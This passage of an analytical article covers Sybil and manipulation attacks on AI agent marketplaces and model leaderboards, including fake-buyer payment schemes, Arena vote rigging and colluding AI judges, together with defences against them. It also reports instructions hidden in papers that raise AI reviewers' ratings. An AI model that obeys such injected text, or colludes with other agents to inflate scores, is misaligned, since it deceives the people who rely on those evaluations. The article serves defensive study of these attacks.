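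The study recommends limiting how much each funder or group can contribute to a score, which does less harm than removal when the test is wrong. The 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain gave each of their 312 agents about 70 ratings on average, and a cap would reduce those to one. A cap would also count thousands of customers of an exchange as one rater, so the market would need a different sign of common control for known exchange wallets. But if exchanges are exempt, an attacker could avoid the cap by funding wallets through one. If each withdrawal costs $1, funding 20 wallets this way costs $20. That is expensive compared with 5 cents, but cheap for an agent with valuable customers.

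### Charging for influence

Xiong and colleagues also recommend tying each rating to a payment or task that the registry can verify, and making influence more expensive as the value at stake rises. Requiring a payment is not enough on its own, because an operator can pay its own agent $100 from another of its wallets and lose only the transaction fee.

A marketplace that handles payments can make false reviews costly by keeping a commission on each sale. If it takes 10% and accepts ratings only from buyers, 20 false reviews of a $40 service cost $80 in commission. The cost rises with the price of the service, but this works only if the commission is non-refundable. A blockchain registry that charges only transaction fees has no such commission to deter false reviews.

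Reports from both sides of a transaction have the same weakness as payments. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes ranking agents by how often others use them and how well they perform. Each client agent signs regular summaries of its calls, including the number that succeeded. The agent that did the work can confirm the number of calls, and the marketplace audits a random 1% to 5% of these relationships. New identities start with little influence.

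If one operator controls both agents, their reports will match perfectly, so the audit needs evidence from outside the pair, such as proof from secure hardware that the work took place. Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested the ranking only in simulation.

### How Anduin follows payments

Anduin, a rating system from researchers at the payments company Circle, makes paying oneself much less useful. It ranks providers separately for each buyer, based on which providers that buyer has already paid, rather than giving each provider a single public score.

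To recommend providers to a buyer, *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts with the providers the buyer already knows and finds other buyers who have paid them. The candidates are the additional providers those buyers have paid. Anduin then treats each payment as a pipe whose width depends on the amount paid, and calculates the maximum "trust" that can flow from the buyer to each candidate. The narrowest part of the network limits this flow.

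Suppose Basket's agent has paid $10 to a mapping service that it trusts. An attacker wants Basket to choose a worthless translation service that the attacker runs:

1. The attacker creates a false buyer and pays $2 from it to the mapping service. This money is gone, because the attacker does not control that service.
2. The false buyer pays $1,000 to the translation service. This costs almost nothing, because the attacker receives the money.
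3. Anduin looks for a route from Basket to the translation service. It runs through the mapping service ($10), the false buyer's payment to that service ($2) and the false buyer's payment to the translation service ($1,000).

The narrowest pipe is $2 wide, so the translation service gets at most $2 of trust. Splitting the money among 100 false buyers doesn't raise that limit, because if each pays the mapping service 2 cents, their pipes still add up to $2. If the attacker spends $50 at the mapping service, the translation service gets at most $10 of trust, because Basket has spent only $10 there.

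The last limit makes the rule safe but not very informative. If several popular candidates all reach $10, Basket cannot tell them apart. Ramji and colleagues found such ties for 78% of the buyers they tested, so they propose two looser rules. The sum rule calculates the flow through each of the other buyers separately and adds the results. The amplified rule widens the pipes from the original buyer in proportion to the number of other buyers who paid both the known provider and the candidate.

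Suppose Basket has paid a known provider $4. One other buyer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. Maximum flow gives the candidate $4 of trust, the sum rule gives $5 (4 + 1), and the amplified rule gives $8. All three rules keep the most important guarantee, which is that under the paper's assumptions, an attacker's service cannot score more than the attacker has paid to outside providers, however many false buyers the attacker creates.

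### Accuracy and the cost of an attack

The researchers used 66.1 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The payments came from 162,882 buyers, went to 50,390 providers and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of 1 cent. (Circle issues USDC, the digital dollar behind most of these payments, so it has an interest in showing that payment records are useful.)

To test accuracy, they calculated rankings from the 90 days up to 21 June and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Only 813 buyers paid a suitable new provider in that time. Each had about 381 candidates on average, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

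The measure of security was how much an attacker would have to spend to put one of its own services first for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking rule | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of taking first place |
|---|---|---|
| Overall use of the provider | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Money that connected buyers paid the provider | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Number of connected buyers who paid the provider | 23.2% | $358 |
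| Anduin, maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Anduin's amplified rule is about as accurate as counting connected buyers, but costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Reaching the top ten would cost $848 if providers were ranked by overall use, compared with $1,145 under the amplified rule. Ranking by overall use makes first place harder to reach, but only because one provider had so many payments that overtaking it would take about 12.8 million transactions.

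The amplified rule's highest reported accuracy in this comparison, 23.6%, comes from a version that reduces the effect of large payments. The researchers calculated attack costs for the version in the table, which scored 22.8%. The more accurate version could be cheaper to attack, because it gives less weight to large genuine payments while counting payments of a few cents almost in full.

The $8,259 equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days. If they kept spending at that rate, an attacker with no other costs would break even after winning a fifth of their business for three months. But the protection varies widely between buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place for that buyer alone would cost $291, or 2.3% of its spending.

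The test also measures where buyers went next, not whether they were satisfied. A buyer who pays once, gets a bad translation and never returns still creates a link in the provider's favour, and 51% of links between buyers and providers consisted of a single payment. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider raised accuracy to 25.5%. Repeat payments are a better sign of satisfaction, although an operator can make many false buyers return on the same days. Some of the 813 "buyers" may also share an operator. Wallets running the same program would tend to pay the same provider next, which would inflate the measured accuracy of any ranking based on similar buyers.

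### Where the guarantee stops

Anduin's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer has already paid. That assumption may often be false in a market where a typical payment is 1 cent and anyone can offer a cheap service.

Suppose Basket once paid $1 to a useful weather service that the attacker secretly runs. Each false buyer can now pay $1 to the weather service and $1 to the attacker's translation service, and the attacker gets both dollars back. Under both the sum rule and the amplified rule, 100 false buyers create $100 of trust for 200 transaction fees, or about $3.40 at the study's average fee of 1.7 cents. Maximum flow, the least accurate of the three rules, is the only one that still protects Basket here, because it would limit the trust to the $1 that Basket paid.

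The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the service the attacker is promoting. It therefore does not cover a provider that serves customers well for a month and then starts to cheat, or a fraudster who buys an established provider. In both cases, honest buyers made the payments behind the score.

A buyer who has not yet made any payments gets no ranking, and a new provider stays unrated until a connected buyer tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, but this would bring back a central authority for the buyers who know least about the market.

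### Which rules can resist false identities

A theorem that Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 helps explain why Anduin gives every buyer a different ranking. As Traupman summarises it, any symmetric reputation system is, in theory, vulnerable to Sybil attacks. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings or payments, so that relabelling the participants leaves the scores the same and no participant has a special position.

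In an extreme attack on a symmetric rating rule, an operator copies the whole market. Suppose the operator's agent ranks 40th in a market of 500. The operator creates 500 false identities and makes them rate one another in exactly the same pattern as the real participants. The rule cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so it must give the copy of the top agent the same score as the top agent, and the operator now owns an agent tied for first place.

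The plain ERC-8004 average is symmetric because it treats every wallet's rating alike, as a median would. But the registry lets users choose which reviewers to count, and a buyer who counts only reviewers it already trusts is using an asymmetric rule. The developers expected services that rate the reviewers to emerge, but Xiong and colleagues found that these did not yet exist.

Ratings in such a market need to start from the buyer's own history, but that isn't enough to protect them. Counting connected buyers starts there too, yet an attacker could take first place for $358 because each fake buyer counts in full after a tiny payment. Anduin does better because it limits each fake buyer's influence to the amount that fake buyer has paid to someone outside the attacker's control.

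Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric rules can resist false identities, but this protection can be limited. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that under maximum flow, no false identity can get a higher score than the attacker who created it. Many false identities can still gain a lot together, because each can have its own score.

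Anduin has this weakness too. The false buyer that paid $2 to the mapping service can pay 25 of the attacker's services instead of one. Anduin calculates the flow to each service separately, so all 25 receive $2 of trust. The only extra cost is 24 transaction fees, about 41 cents in total. An attacker who can afford first place can therefore fill much of the first page, and a buyer who distrusts the top result may choose another of the attacker's services.

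Anduin could make the 25 services share the $2, leaving each with 8 cents. But honest providers with the same customers would also have to share their trust, and good services in the same field often have many customers in common. A marketplace that registers operators can do better by showing each operator only once in a list of results. It can also give each operator one rating per agent. The theorem assumes that anyone can create identities freely, so a marketplace that reliably ties ratings to distinct operators can use an ordinary average or median without facing this attack.

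## Protecting model leaderboards and other evaluations

Customers and investors use public rankings to compare AI models, so moving up a few places can be worth far more to a developer than a few good ratings are to a marketplace agent. The best-known ranking is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, two models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names.

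### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, on the scale that chess uses for its Elo ratings. If models A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the formula is:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. The site picks the ratings that best fit all the votes.

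Suppose a leaderboard has only two models, and each has beaten the other 1,500 times. An attacker adds 300 false wins for one of them. It now has 1,800 wins in 3,300 battles, so its win rate rises from 50% to 54.5%, and its lead is

400 × log₁₀(1,800 / 1,500) ≈ 32 points

That is a large lead by Arena's standards. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top-ranked model beat the 20th in only 58% of battles, which corresponds to a lead of 56 points. However, the example overstates the effect of 300 votes on the real site, because a rating there also depends on thousands of battles against other models.

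Blind pairing makes the attack harder. An attacker who cannot tell which model wrote which answer will vote against the favoured model as often as for it. The attacker also cannot choose which models are paired. If a site has 190 models and draws them evenly, a given model appears in about 1% of battles, so an attacker needs nearly 30,000 battles to encounter it 300 times.

### How many false votes move a model

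Anonymous labels do not fully conceal which model wrote an answer, because each model has a distinctive writing style. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple programs to recognise a chosen model by the words in its answers. With suitable questions, accuracy exceeded 95% for most of the 22 models they tested. They also simulated attacks using about 1.7 million real votes. Three of the researchers belonged to the Chatbot Arena team, which said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the live ranking.

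| Goal in the simulation | False votes for the model | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 4th place | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st place | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 128th place | 126 | 10,000 |
| From 129th to 125th place | 381 | 24,000 |

An interaction is any question the attacker submits, with or without a vote. The vote counts are probably too low, because they seem to leave out votes cast after the program mistook another model for the chosen one. The counts are about 1.5% of the interactions, which is how often the chosen model would appear. With a 5% error rate, those mistakes would outnumber the correct matches.

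At a minute each, 206,000 interactions would take one person about 3,400 hours. A hundred agents could do the work in a day and a half.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Ratings are relative, so a vote between two other models can also help the model the attacker favours. In a simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four if the attacker voted only in battles involving that model.

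The researchers also ran a more realistic test, in which a program had to identify each of 25 models. The average gain was five places for an attacker with the full voting history and three for one who saw only the public ratings. The program identified the right model about 79% of the time. When the researchers tried it on answers from the real site, it recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30.

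Later work suggests that recognition remains a problem. In a simulation in *InterPol* (2026), moving a fifth-placed model to first took 45,800 interactions, or 22,200 if the attacker also voted against higher-ranked rivals. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) recognised image models with 91% accuracy.

### What each defence adds to the cost

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack by adding three things: the accounts, the interactions and the program that recognises the model. Without defences, one account is enough and interactions are almost free, so the attacker pays only for the program, at most $440. (Chatbot Arena always had some defences, such as bot detection.)

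The table applies their formula to the attack with 206,000 interactions. The $440 and $2.20 are their figures. The account price, $3 a month, is what the Community Notes study assumed for a phone-verified account. The other numbers are my assumptions.

| Defence | Calculation | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Login, with at most 100 interactions per account | 2,060 accounts at $3 | $6,180 |
| A CAPTCHA for each interaction | 206,000 at $0.002 | $412 |
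| A new question for each interaction | 206,000 at $2.20 | $453,200 |

Login and rate limits depend on each other, because an attacker needs only one account if there is no limit, and a limit is easy to avoid if no login is required. With a daily limit of 100 interactions per account, an attacker who spreads the work over 30 days needs only 69 accounts, which cost $207. A lifetime limit on how many votes count from each account would be much stronger. It would probably affect few honest visitors, since the average user in the study's data had cast 3.5 votes.

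Attacking a leaderboard that requires new questions probably costs far less than estimated. The estimate, which makes this requirement look like the best defence, assumes that the attacker must train a new program for each question, but Min and colleagues' program still worked on questions it had never seen.

A site can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Honest voters tend to agree about which models are strong, so an attacker who votes at random whenever the favoured model is absent soon stands out. Attackers can avoid this by following the public ranking in those battles. Huang and colleagues therefore tested a defence in which the site secretly adds small random errors to the ratings it publishes, so that it can detect accounts that follow the altered ranking. Larger errors catch more attackers but make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

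Min and colleagues evaded the usual test for abnormal voting by making about 20% of their votes normal ones. The detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They also tried discarding every vote in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning had lost, but the attack still gained six or seven places instead of about ten. This filter also discards honest votes, because a model with a 70% chance of winning should still lose 30% of the time, and removing those losses makes strong models look stronger than they are.

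### Arena's defences since 2025

Arena has since adopted several of these ideas. In September 2025 it added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In January 2026 it began applying its checks for leaked model names more consistently and removing duplicate votes from its image and video rankings. In March it limited voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Before that, other members of its Discord community could vote too.

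In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. The additional genuine votes reduce the effect of each false one. But the new votes had their own biases, such as favoring models from the same company as the one the visitor had just been using, so Arena added a correction.

I found no published test of these defences on the live site. The changelog does not give the number of votes the anomaly filter removes, and outsiders cannot easily find out. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, invites anyone to audit the leaderboard with its public data. But *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data it used does not identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes. An auditor can use such data to check the arithmetic, but not to check whether the voters were different people.

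In the most recent study, *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) also avoided the live site for ethical reasons, and used about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so on Arena's text ranking, which has over 5 million, 2% would be about 100,000. Smaller rankings, such as those for coding or search, are much easier to manipulate.

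They also describe an attack that needs no dishonest votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask questions in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer they prefer. In the simulation, up to 10,000 such battles moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. A test for strange voting would probably miss this, because each vote is sincere. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight. That would keep Hungarian questions from dominating the ranking, but an attacker can choose a less obvious category, and the site has to decide how much Hungarian should count.

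### Entering many models and publishing the best

A developer can also raise its ranking without manipulating votes, by entering several versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many variants privately on Chatbot Arena and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. According to a passage quoted by Willison, the researchers learned of the practice after asking why their own model appeared in so few battles. Some of them therefore had an interest in the outcome.

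Choosing the best score exaggerates quality even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten identical models in 1,000 battles each, the minimum that Arena requires. If their opponents are about as good, each rating has a standard error (a typical chance error) of about 11 points, and the highest of the ten ratings will be about 17 points too high on average. With 27 variants, it will be about 22 points too high. If the top 20 models are evenly spaced over 56 points, an extra 17 points would raise a model by about six places.

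The remedy for this kind of luck is to collect new votes after the developer has chosen. If the winner takes part in another 9,000 battles, the original 1,000 make up a tenth of its record, and the expected error falls from 17 points to less than 2. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias fades quickly for this reason. Since September 2025, the site has labeled an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its public release.

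Private testing can still give developers an advantage after new votes come in, because the site shares conversations from the tests with them, and they can use these to train models that suit Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues estimated that even limited extra data could improve results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer that.

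A developer could also have one model tested and release another. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been a version customised to please voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). Under the 2026 policy, a developer that publishes a score before releasing the model must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

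Arena's policy still lets developers test several variants privately, and this option is now open to all of them. That is fairer, but a large company can afford to train more variants than a small one. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to keep every tested variant visible and limit how many a developer may submit at once.

### Is this a Sybil attack?

Submitting multiple entries resembles a Sybil attack because it gives one party extra chances to rank well. Hays and colleagues give the example of several developers with equally good models. If there are ten developers, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters ten copies, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or 53%. Collecting fresh votes does not prevent this when all the copies stay on the public ranking, because each copy is scored on its own votes and chance affects each score separately. In simulations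 based on Arena's ratings in January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy.

A developer that enters several copies of a model on a leaderboard usually does so under its own name and within the rules. It gains from chance errors in the ratings, not from extra votes, since the copies do not vote. The site can therefore change how it scores entries from the same company and has less need to search for hidden links between accounts.

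Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank its own models in advance. No model may then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If a developer enters two copies of a model, and the one it ranked first gets 1,490 points while the other gets 1,510, the site lowers the second score to 1,490. The extra copy no longer helps, because the developer had to rank the copies before seeing which would get a higher score by luck. Hays and colleagues prove that this rule removes nearly all the benefit of copying when there are enough models and votes.

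The rule can be unfair to a good model whose developer wrongly ranked a weaker one above it. A second version avoids most of this unfairness by ignoring the developer's order when the votes clearly separate the two models. Both versions depend on knowing which models belong to the same developer, so a company could escape the rule by entering copies through a subsidiary or a friendly start-up, which would be much closer to an ordinary Sybil attack.

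Copies of other companies' models can also change a ranking. Fleisig and colleagues simulated boosting a model by adding ten copies of another that it usually beats but its rivals often lose to. One model rose from 19th to fourth place, although most gained far less. Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.7 to 2.8. Refusing entries that duplicate a listed model is simpler, at least where the site can recognise them.

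### When agents grade agents

Many evaluations now use AI judges because human votes are slow and expensive. Arena itself has used one in its ranking of agents since October 2026, to decide whether a command failed. AI judges remove the need to check whether voters are human, but the same operator may supply both the contestant and the judge.

Suppose 20 equally good agents grade one another from 0 to 100, and an honest judge gives every agent 70. One operator secretly runs five of the agents, which give each other 100 and everyone else 0. The other 15 belong to different operators and grade honestly.

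| Scoring rule | The operator's agents | Their rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all grades | 76.3 | 51.6 |
| No grades for agents with the same operator | 70.0 | 51.6 |
| The same, with one grade per operator | 70.0 | 65.3 |
| Median of all grades | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Banning operators from grading their own agents leaves most of the advantage in place here, because an operator gains more by marking rivals down. Using the median score works well in this example but, as with market ratings, fails once one operator supplies most of the judges. Organizers should therefore choose judges independently of the contestants, or at least count each operator once.

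An AI judge may favour a contestant that uses the same model, even if different people run them and nobody arranged it. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Organisers should ask which model each agent uses and, where they can, choose judges built on different models from the contestants.

Contestants can also manipulate an independent judge. *SafeReview* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers and found that instructions hidden in a paper raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.33. For one of Google's models, the increase was 4.26 points. Removing invisible text before the judge reads a submission would stop the simplest attempts, but an author can put persuasive instructions in ordinary sentences.

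Organisers can check for both problems by mixing in submissions whose quality they already know, including some with planted instructions. They should remove any judge that gives a bad one a high grade. This would catch a judge that is easy to fool, but it could miss one that recognises and favours its own operator's agents while grading everyone else fairly. When results are close, people should regrade a random sample without knowing who submitted the work. Even then, a narrow lead is weak evidence of a real difference. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two human votes from Chatbot Arena data swapped first and second place, and that rankings by AI judges were about as fragile.
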